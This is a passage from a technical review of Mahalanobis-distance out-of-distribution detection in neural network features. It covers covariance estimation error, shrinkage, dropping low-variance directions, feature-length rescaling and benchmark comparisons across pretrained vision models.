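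If, for example, the ratio averaged 2 in the high-variance group, it would average 3.28 in the low-variance group. The best weights would then be about 0.50/λᵢ and 0.70/λᵢ, so the low-variance directions should count even more than in the Mahalanobis distance. Di Salvo and colleagues did not report the two averages, and a few directions with very little ID energy can dominate an average of ratios.

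The result also comes from an easy pair of datasets. The plain principal-subspace residual already had an AUROC of 100% on MIDOG's far-OOD images, which include FNAC2019, so the weights could not improve it. On the near-OOD images, where better weights could help, MaRS was only 0.5 points above that residual, and there is no similar analysis of the directions for these images.

### Why the smallest variances are unreliable

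The Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory gives the size of the estimation error in a simple case. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as the expected pattern of eigenvalues for a network's activations on ID data. Suppose the data are pure noise with the same variance σ² in all d directions. With n samples, where n is larger than d, nearly all the estimated eigenvalues lie between

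σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and σ²(1 + √(d/n))²

All the true eigenvalues equal σ², so the whole spread is error. For 512 directions and a true variance of 1, the limits are:

| Samples | Smallest estimate | Largest estimate | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.94 | 36 |

With 1,000 samples, the direction with the smallest estimated variance gets 36 times the weight of the direction with the largest, although their true variances are equal. A new ID input contributes about 12 to the squared distance along the direction with the smallest estimate, instead of the correct 1. The same selection effect caused some of the false alarms on industrial images.

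The skin-lesion test had 1,535 training images and 384 features, so the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. With a larger, 768-feature backbone, the lower limit would be 0.09. Di Salvo and colleagues found that *Mahalanobis++* generally did worse with the larger backbone while MaRS did not, and attributed this to unreliable covariance estimates. But MaRS inverts a covariance matrix of the same size, so estimation error alone does not explain the difference.

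Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated the problem in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. Their ID data formed two Gaussian clusters with equal variance in every direction, and the OOD points lay eight units from the nearest cluster. In 2,000 dimensions with 1,000 training points per cluster, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a sample with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 training points per cluster, the two methods had similar AUROCs.

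The outcome changed in another 2022 simulation, where the low-variance directions were a true property of the ID data and not a result of estimation error. Of the 2,000 ID features, 1,000 had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, while the OOD features were uncorrelated. This correlation gives the ID data 999 directions with variance 0.5, along which OOD inputs have twice the energy. The t statistic for the difference between the average distances of ID and OOD inputs grew from 95 to 1,278. A true low-variance signal spread over many directions can therefore outweigh considerable estimation error.

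Maciejewski and colleagues also tested real classifiers, where simpler distances sometimes did better. These are their 2022 AUROCs (%):

| ID data and network | OOD data | Euclidean | Per-feature scaling | Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | Mahalanobis, shared covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.00 | 86.59 | 89.33 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38 | 86.30 | 85.91 | 78.18 |
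| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.21 | 85.85 | 81.31 | 81.82 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29 | 69.77 | 69.42 | 65.65 |

In every row, a distance that ignores correlations beat both Mahalanobis distances. The researchers blamed the number of samples, but their results suggest another cause. On CIFAR-10, the shared covariance is estimated from 50,000 images and each class covariance from 5,000, yet the shared version did 7.7 points worse on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100. The gap between the distances of training and test images was also no larger with the shared covariance than with the Euclidean distance. A likelier explanation is that varying feature lengths degrade the Mahalanobis distance, as Müller and Hein found in 2025.

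### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for noisy eigenvalues is to mix the estimated covariance C with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_α = (1 − α) C + α λ̄ I

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and α lies between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, and each eigenvalue becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄. No direction can then get a weight above 1/(αλ̄). At α = 0 the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at α = 1 it ranks inputs like the Euclidean distance.

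Shrinkage also weakens real signals. In the residual with variances 1 and 0.01, α = 0.1 raises the smaller variance to about 0.06. The unusual input's score falls from 26 to 5.3 and the typical ID input's score falls from 2 to 1.2, so their ratio drops from 13 to about 4.

A common way to choose α is the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Rippel and colleagues used it for their industrial images. But the squared error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance matrix, in which the small ones matter most, so the formula's α may not be the best one for detection.

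Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the benefit on intent classifiers with only five training utterances per intent. They first showed that the covariance was the weak point. On the ROSTD dataset, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 60 utterances had an AUROC of 84.98% when the covariance came from those 60. With the same model and a covariance from about 30,000 utterances, it reached 98.92%. They then compared estimators that use only the few utterances available. The 2023 AUROCs (%) were:

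| Dataset | Utterances | Plain covariance | Variances only | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 |

With 1,500 utterances from CLINC150, the gain had vanished (96.07% for the plain covariance and 96.05% with shrinkage).

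The large gains come from directions in which the sample has no variance. Fifteen utterances give a covariance matrix with at most 14 positive eigenvalues, and RoBERTa has 768 features. The pseudoinverse ignores the other 754 directions, while shrinkage gives each of them the same weight, 1/(αλ̄). With so little data, the shrunken distance is therefore mostly the unweighted length of the residual outside the 14 directions.

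Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariances of ImageNet classes differ by more than chance would explain. They therefore gave each class its own covariance but shrank it towards the shared one, with a strength learned from the data. The full matrices could still overfit in high dimensions, so they added a version that estimates only variances.

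### Cutting off the smallest directions

A cruder remedy is the partial distance, which uses only the k directions with the most variance. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu choose k without OOD data. They start with the leading directions that hold 95% of the variance, and extend the set to 99% if the eigenvalue at the 95% cutoff is below 1% of the largest one.

They tested the rule on three vision-language models with four ID datasets, each with near-OOD and far-OOD images. It had a higher average AUROC than both the full Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 cases. The largest gains over the full distance were five to eight points, on far-OOD images for ImageNet. On MIDOG the near-OOD gains were 0.3 to 1.0 points.

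This seems to contradict the analysis in *MaRS*, which found the strongest deviations in the low-variance directions of the same kind of images. But *MaRS* counts every direction past 90% of the variance as low-variance, while the cutoff in *ReMaD* is often 99%. The directions between these two cutoffs could be useful, and those past 99% mostly noise. The two studies also used different backbones, and only one used an autoencoder.

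Dropping feature directions is hard to avoid when there are far more features than images. The liver-scan detector in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) had 337 training scans, so at most 336 directions could have nonzero estimated variance. It reached an AUROC of 90% with only two directions, but this figure is rough because the test set had only 27 scans.

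Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the test to four liver models. Reducing the dimensions first worked better than averaging neighbouring features. Without reduction, the distance to the nearest training scans did far better than the Mahalanobis distance. They took this as a reason to doubt that the features are Gaussian, but a badly estimated covariance would also produce this result.

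### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, object to removing feature directions. Unusual training images can inflate the variance along some directions, so OOD inputs that deviate along them look ordinary. They argue that methods that remove directions with extreme variance reduce this effect, but may also remove important information about the ID data and do not adjust for each input.

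Their alternative keeps every direction and changes the covariance for each new input. They scale feature vectors to length one and compute the shared class covariance C. For a new input z, they take g, the part of z that lies in the low-variance directions, and use the smallest value over classes of

(z − μₖ)ᵀ (C − ggᵀ)⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Subtracting ggᵀ lowers the variance along the input's own residual, which should make the distance more sensitive there. The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse turns the score into

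(z − μₖ)ᵀC⁻¹(z − μₖ) + ((z − μₖ)ᵀC⁻¹g)² / (1 − p), with p = gᵀC⁻¹g

The added term is positive, as intended, only if p is below 1. Guo and colleagues measured values of p far above 1 on ImageNet networks. The matrix C − ggᵀ then has a negative eigenvalue, and the added term reduces the distance.

For example, suppose the high-variance directions contribute 500 to the squared distance, the class mean's component in the low-variance directions has a squared Mahalanobis length of 100, and the angle between that component and g is 60° after whitening.

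| | p | Ordinary squared distance | Added term | Adjusted squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 400 | 800 | −225.6 | 574.4 |
| Same input with g twice as long | 1,600 | 1,800 | −1,225.8 | 574.2 |

The length of the residual cancels almost completely, so the score depends almost entirely on its direction. Guo and colleagues also found that OOD inputs tend to have longer residuals than ID inputs, so the score discards a useful signal. It also discards the noise in that length, which may be why it works.

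The gains differ between networks. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the adjusted score reached an AUROC of 87.43% on a ResNet-50, against 82.49% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one and 68.36% on raw features. Most of the improvement over raw features came from the scaling. On a vision transformer, the adjusted score and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw features both reached 94.27%. The comparisons include virtual-logit matching, *NECO* and *WDiscOOD*, but not the same distance with its lowest-variance directions removed, which would test the objection directly.

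On near-OOD images with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adjustment raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 from 68.78% to 79.83%. The relative Mahalanobis distance, in which the directions shared by all classes cancel, reached 84.71% without the adjustment and 85.48% with it.

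## Many pretrained vision models: where the signal lies in each

Guo and colleagues' adjustment of the covariance greatly helped a ResNet-50 but barely helped a vision transformer. To see how much such results depend on the network, Janiak and colleagues tested the same Mahalanobis detectors on 22 publicly available transformers. They differ in size and pretraining. Some learned from labelled images, some learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and the rest are CLIP models and DINOv2. Many also had a final round of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

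ImageNet-1K was the ID data throughout. They fitted the class means and the shared covariance on its training images and measured the FPR95 between its validation images and five OOD datasets. NINCO and SSB-hard are near-OOD, and iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures are far-OOD. These are some of the FPR95s (%), averaged over the five datasets:

| Network | Training data | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
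|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-1K | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-21K | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| ViT, large size | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 33.8 | 41.4 |

The three base-size ViTs differ only in their training data, yet the FPR95 of the class-conditional distance ranges from 35.7% to 53.2%. Classification accuracy predicted these differences poorly.

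The relative distance, which subtracts the single-Gaussian distance to remove what all classes share, had a lower average FPR95 on 15 of the 22 networks. Its largest gains were on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern for BERT in 2021. DINOv2 was an exception, with the relative distance performing 7.6 points worse.

### Separation along each direction

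To see which directions detect OOD images, Janiak and colleagues computed a separation score for each principal direction of the shared covariance. Let aᵢ(z) = (uᵢᵀ(z − μₖ))² be the squared deviation of an input along direction i from its nearest class mean. The separation is

Sᵢ = (average of aᵢ over OOD images − average of aᵢ over ID images) / λᵢ

A positive Sᵢ means that OOD images add more to the Mahalanobis sum along that direction than ID images do. The Sᵢ sum to the difference between the average OOD and ID scores. If ID test images vary as much as the training images, Sᵢ equals the ratio of OOD to ID energy, minus one.

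They then recomputed the FPR95 with only the first K directions, which have the most variance, and again with only the last K, which have the least. Both versions use the same number of directions, so that number can't explain a difference between them, whereas it could in Kamoi and Kobayashi's 2020 split into nine and 503.

The results differed from network to network in three ways.

- Large separation along many directions did not guarantee a low FPR95. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K separated OOD from ID images more strongly along many directions than BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K. Their FPR95s were nevertheless similar, at 40.2% and 43.6% on average and 50.6% and 47.5% on NINCO.
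- Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a small number of high-variance directions, and others needed most of the 768.
- In some networks the low-variance directions did most of the work. The clearest case is the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which owed its best FPR95 mainly to the last part of the spectrum.

That ViT is weak evidence for the low-variance account, because its full class-conditional distance had the third-highest FPR95 of the 22 networks. If the low-variance directions work best alone, the high-variance ones probably add more noise than signal. This may be because a network trained on ImageNet-21K still separates many categories that the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes don't distinguish, which would add variance within each class. Janiak and colleagues did not test this explanation. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the same architecture had an FPR95 17.5 points lower.

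### Why a large separation can fail

The separation compares average scores, but the FPR95 also depends on how far the scores spread around those averages. Suppose the ID and OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same spread.

| | Gap between the averages | Standard deviation | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 200 | 150 | 62% |
| Network B | 100 | 40 | 20% |

Network A has twice the separation and three times the FPR95. If the features were independent and Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the ID scores would have a standard deviation of about 39. A spread as wide as network A's would therefore mean that the features are far from independent or far from Gaussian.

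To study this spread, Janiak and colleagues wrote the squared Mahalanobis distance as a product of two factors:

‖δ‖² · Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ

Here δ is the deviation from the mean, and pᵢ is the share of its squared length that lies along direction i. They call the first factor size and the second stretch. Stretch is the average of the weights 1/λᵢ that the deviation actually meets. For three directions with variances 100, 1 and 0.01:

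| Deviations | Size | Stretch | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.1 (typical ID input) | 101.01 | 0.030 | 3 |
| 10, 1, 0.5 | 101.25 | 0.267 | 27 |
| 30, 1, 0.1 | 901.01 | 0.012 | 11 |

An unusual deviation in a low-variance direction raises the stretch and barely changes the size. An unusual deviation in a high-variance direction raises the size but lowers the stretch, so the two changes partly cancel. Size and stretch also tended to move in opposite directions among ID images.

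Janiak and colleagues also altered the deviations artificially. Rotating them at random left their size unchanged but changed how much the stretch varied, and giving every image the same shares pᵢ removed all variation in stretch. Both results follow from the formula, so they confirm the algebra but are not evidence that less variation improves detection.

### Which variances each score follows

They next asked which properties of the ID features go with good detection. For each network, they computed the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance W, the between-class covariance B and the total covariance T = W + B, summarised each set in several ways, and correlated the summaries with detection performance.

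The relative distance's performance correlated most strongly with properties of W, so it depended on how compact the classes were. The single-Gaussian distance's performance correlated mainly with properties of T and B. The class-conditional distance fell between the two.

The result for the single Gaussian is expected, since its score inverts T. The result for the relative distance is less obvious, because that score depends on the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along each direction, and therefore also on B. Some strong correlations will appear by chance, because there are more than thirty summaries per score and only about twenty networks, several of them closely related.

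The between-class variance also partly describes the effect of fine-tuning. It tended to grow with fine-tuning while the within-class variance stayed about the same, so the classes moved apart without each one becoming more spread out.

### A predictor from the ID features alone

Two properties turned up repeatedly in these correlations, and Janiak and colleagues combined them into a single predictor that needs no OOD data.

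The local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the data explore around a given point. It uses the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r_k) ]

If the points fill m dimensions evenly, the share of neighbours within a fraction t of the largest distance is tᵐ, so when m is large, most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. Three neighbours at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give an estimate of 9.1 for m, while three at 0.2, 0.6 and 1 give 1.4. The reported estimates use 50 neighbours and are averaged over the dataset.

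The other property is the size of the slope of the within-class spectrum, |s|, where s is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the eigenvalues of W against their rank. It measures how unequal the Mahalanobis weights are. If the eigenvalues of a network with 768 features followed the line exactly, an |s| of 0.005 would give the last direction about 46 times the weight of the first, and an |s| of 0.01 would give it about 2,100 times the weight.

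The predictor is the product m·|s|, and lower values went with a lower FPR95 across networks and for all the Mahalanobis variants. In their conference slides, Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.85. The sign is probably negative because the slides multiply m by the slope s, which is negative, instead of |s|.

For two networks with the same local dimension, the predictor ranks the one with the flatter spectrum higher, even though its low-variance directions get less extra weight. This fits poorly with the idea that the distance works because it weights low-variance directions heavily.

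The intuition Janiak and colleagues offer only partly fits their predictor, the product of local dimension and slope. They argue that a network with a low local dimension needs very compact classes, which they associate with a steep slope, while a network with a high local dimension can do with less compact ones. By that argument, a network with a low dimension and a flat slope should detect poorly, yet such a network has the lowest product. They also derived the product from the same networks they tested it on, so it is unclear how well it would do on new ones.

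### Rescaling the feature length

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides every feature vector by its length. Janiak and colleagues generalised this by dividing by a power of the length, z/‖z‖ᶜ, which changes a vector's length from r to r^(1−c) and keeps its direction the same.

| Exponent c | Length 4 becomes | Length 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 81 |
| 0 (original features) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
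| 1 (*Mahalanobis++*) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Exponents between 0 and 1 shrink the differences in length, and negative exponents enlarge them. For most exponents above 1, the lengths overshoot one, although Janiak and colleagues describe these exponents as pushing features towards length one. At c = 2 the longest vectors become the shortest, and the ratio between lengths is as large as at the start.

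Rescaling changes both the within-class covariance and the distances between neighbours, and therefore both factors of the predictor. The best exponent varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. To choose one without OOD data, they computed m·|s| on ID images for exponents from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and picked the exponent at the most pronounced peak or dip inside that range.

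The link between this rule and the predictor is weak. Networks with a low product tended to detect OOD inputs well, but within one network the product usually peaks at some exponent, and the rule then selects that exponent. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation across networks need not determine the best exponent within one. They justify the rule instead by arguing that the product tracks how much the logarithm of the ID scores varies. The evidence for this is modest. They fitted a formula based on m, |s| and the curvature of the spectrum separately to each network, and its median rank correlation with the measured variation was 0.54. The interquartile range was 0.67, so at least a quarter of the networks had a correlation of 0.33 or less.

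### Averages over the networks

These are the average FPR95s (%) of the main scores. The twelve networks in the second column were all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and they are among the 21 in the other columns.

| Score | 12 networks, five OOD datasets | 21 networks, five OOD datasets | 21 networks, NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 52.7 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Largest logit | 53.0 | 49.6 | 63.5 |
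| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Virtual-logit matching | 38.2 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis, original features | 37.2 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis, length one | 36.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis, chosen exponent | 35.3 | 37.2 | 44.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, original features | 37.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length one | 36.1 | 37.5 | 42.1 |
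| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen exponent | 35.8 | 37.3 | 41.8 |

Scaling the features to length one lowered the FPR95 of the class-conditional distance on 17 of the 21 networks, but raised it from 35.7% to 38.7% on the base-size ViT trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet-1K. Choosing the exponent lowered the FPR95 by another 0.4 to 0.7 points on average, which is small compared with the differences between networks. On the large EVA02 network, the chosen exponent raised the FPR95 to 40.2%, from 37.0% with the original features.

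Virtual-logit matching beat the class-conditional distance on the original features in 14 of the 21 networks. Its largest improvements were on networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, such as the EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21K (32.9% against 56.5%). But its average was five points worse on the near-OOD images of NINCO, so its advantage came from the other datasets.

Near-OOD detection remained poor for every score. According to the slides by Janiak and colleagues, the class-conditional distance with unit-length features accepted 20.6% of far-OOD images and 59.0% of near-OOD images on the twelve networks. With the chosen exponent, the figures were 20.2% and 57.8%.

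Janiak and colleagues included the single-Gaussian distance in their correlations but not in their averages. We therefore can't tell from their tables whether using a single Gaussian without class labels works as well as using one mean per class on these networks.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD rankings

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) also includes convolutional networks in its benchmark and separates near-OOD from far-OOD on the same five datasets. Each table cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC (%).

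| Network | Virtual-logit matching | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | Class-conditional, length one | Relative, length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.04 / 92.61 | 55.44 / 74.10 | 74.71 / 95.13 | 75.75 / 85.22 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 73.04 / 93.44 | 57.45 / 81.24 | 77.81 / 95.42 | 78.72 / 90.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 78.10 / 93.88 | 79.64 / 92.87 | 81.49 / 93.80 | 82.34 / 93.88 |
| ViT | 77.03 / 92.93 | 79.03 / 92.65 | 79.87 / 93.29 | 80.07 / 92.64 |
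| Swin | 75.31 / 93.26 | 75.20 / 91.51 | 78.92 / 93.67 | 79.70 / 92.44 |
| MaxViT | 77.84 / 93.80 | 79.34 / 91.76 | 80.96 / 93.72 | 80.72 / 92.73 |

Scaling the features to length one added about 20 points on near-OOD images for the two ResNets and less than four points for the other networks. The unscaled Mahalanobis distance failed only on the ResNets, so this agrees with Müller and Hein's explanation that varying feature lengths cause the failures.

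Virtual-logit matching was 2.7 to 4.8 points worse than *Mahalanobis++* on near-OOD images in all six networks. On far-OOD images it was at most 2.5 points worse, and slightly better on two networks. The length of a low-variance residual thus seems to be a good sign that an image is clearly different from the training images, but a weaker sign that it shows an unfamiliar class of similar objects.

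The relative distance cancels the directions that all classes share. In the ResNet-50 row, its AUROC was one point higher than that of the class-conditional distance on near-OOD images but ten points lower on far-OOD images. On Textures alone, the AUROC fell from 98.34% to 81.18%. Much of the far-OOD signal in this network therefore probably lies in the shared directions. In the ViT, where no direction has to cancel, using the relative distance changed the AUROC by less than a point on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

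Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores on smaller ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet). They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's features, and for each case listed the scores that a rank test could not distinguish from the best one.

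| OOD data | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy score and largest logit | No clear winner; reconstruction error, virtual-logit matching and *Mahalanobis++* all appear |
| Middle | Energy score, cosine with a class mean, distance to the decision boundary | Reconstruction error after a nonlinear map, for three of the four ID datasets |
| Far | Cosine with a class mean, distance to the decision boundary, nearest neighbours | Residual length and virtual-logit matching |

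They relate the difference to neural collapse. In VGG-13, the class means nearly matched the classifier's weight vectors, and scores that compare an input with the classes did well. The fine-tuned transformers had collapsed much less, and residual and reconstruction scores did best on them.

The Mahalanobis scores rarely appeared on these lists. *Mahalanobis++* beat the original distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but seldom came close to the best score. On 47 ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the original distance was best in 6%. Results on small datasets therefore poorly predict which detector will perform best on ImageNet.

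One of their experiments tested the effect of removing the low-variance directions. They projected the features onto the directions with the most variance and then computed the same scores. On VGG-13 this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, so the low-variance directions usually hurt its performance there. The improved distance was still not among the best scores.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the best scores from measures of neural collapse. On ResNet-18, a predictor trained on VGG-13 cut the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80% relative to always using the strongest single score. On the 47 ImageNet models, it did no better than a random shortlist of the same length. Predictors based on the shape of the ID features may work only between closely related networks, which is a reason for caution about m·|s| too.

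### Near-OOD signal inside a class's own subspace

Near-OOD images resemble the ID classes, and Shin and Kim argue that they therefore activate the typical features of their predicted class much as ID images do. A score that measures how unusual an image is overall, such as the length of a residual, would then miss them. Shin and Kim instead looked for the signal in how an image deviates within the few directions that matter most for one class.

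1. Scale each feature vector to length one.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each vector as a combination of at most 32 out of 6,144 learned directions.
3. For each class, take the 16 learned directions that are most active on its training images, and compute an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span.
4. Compute the mean and covariance of the class's training images in these 16 coordinates, and add 0.001 to each variance.
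5. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance in the subspace of its predicted class, and ignore the part of the vector outside it.
6. Standardise this number on ID images and add half of it to another detector's standardised score.

The addition raised the near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors they tried on all seven networks. It also helped every one of 714 combinations of two existing detectors, which is good evidence that the existing scores do not contain the same information. To find out which part of the method matters, they varied the subspace and the covariance and added the result to *Mahalanobis++*. These are the near-OOD AUROCs (%):

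| 16 directions | Covariance | ViT | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*Mahalanobis++* alone) | | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| Most active for the class | One per class | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| Most active for the class | Shared by all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| Most active for the class | None (plain squared length) | 80.33 | 75.46 | 80.04 |
| Highest variance within the class | One per class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |
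| Random | One per class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| All directions instead of 16 | One per class, with shrinkage | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |

Random directions added nothing. The 16 highest-variance directions of each class did as well as the autoencoder's, with a mean AUROC over the seven networks of 79.70%, compared with 79.73% for the autoencoder's, and they were the best choice on five networks. The sparse autoencoder is therefore not essential, though its results varied less between networks. Using a few well-chosen directions also worked better than using all of them, perhaps because the others mostly add noise or because a full covariance matrix per class is hard to estimate.

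This is evidence that high-variance directions carry near-OOD signal, as Ren and colleagues found in 2021 with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. But *Mahalanobis++* already uses all directions, so Shin and Kim's test measures what the class subspace adds to them. They did not try the 16 directions with the lowest variance, and their method would also reduce the weight of such directions. It adds 0.001 to each variance, which caps every weight at 1,000. For unit-length vectors with 768 features, the average variance is at most 0.0013, so directions with much less variance than average would lose most of their extra weight.

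The number of directions needed per class again depends on the network. Reducing it from 16 to two hurt detection most in networks where a few directions hold most of the variance, and had little effect in most of the transformers.

On the ViT, the combined score raised the near-OOD AUROC of *Mahalanobis++* by 1.2 points but lowered its far-OOD AUROC by one point. The far-OOD losses were concentrated on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors got worse on the ViT and on Swin. Shin and Kim suggest that close-up pictures of surfaces contain no object and so deviate little within the subspace of whatever class the network predicts.
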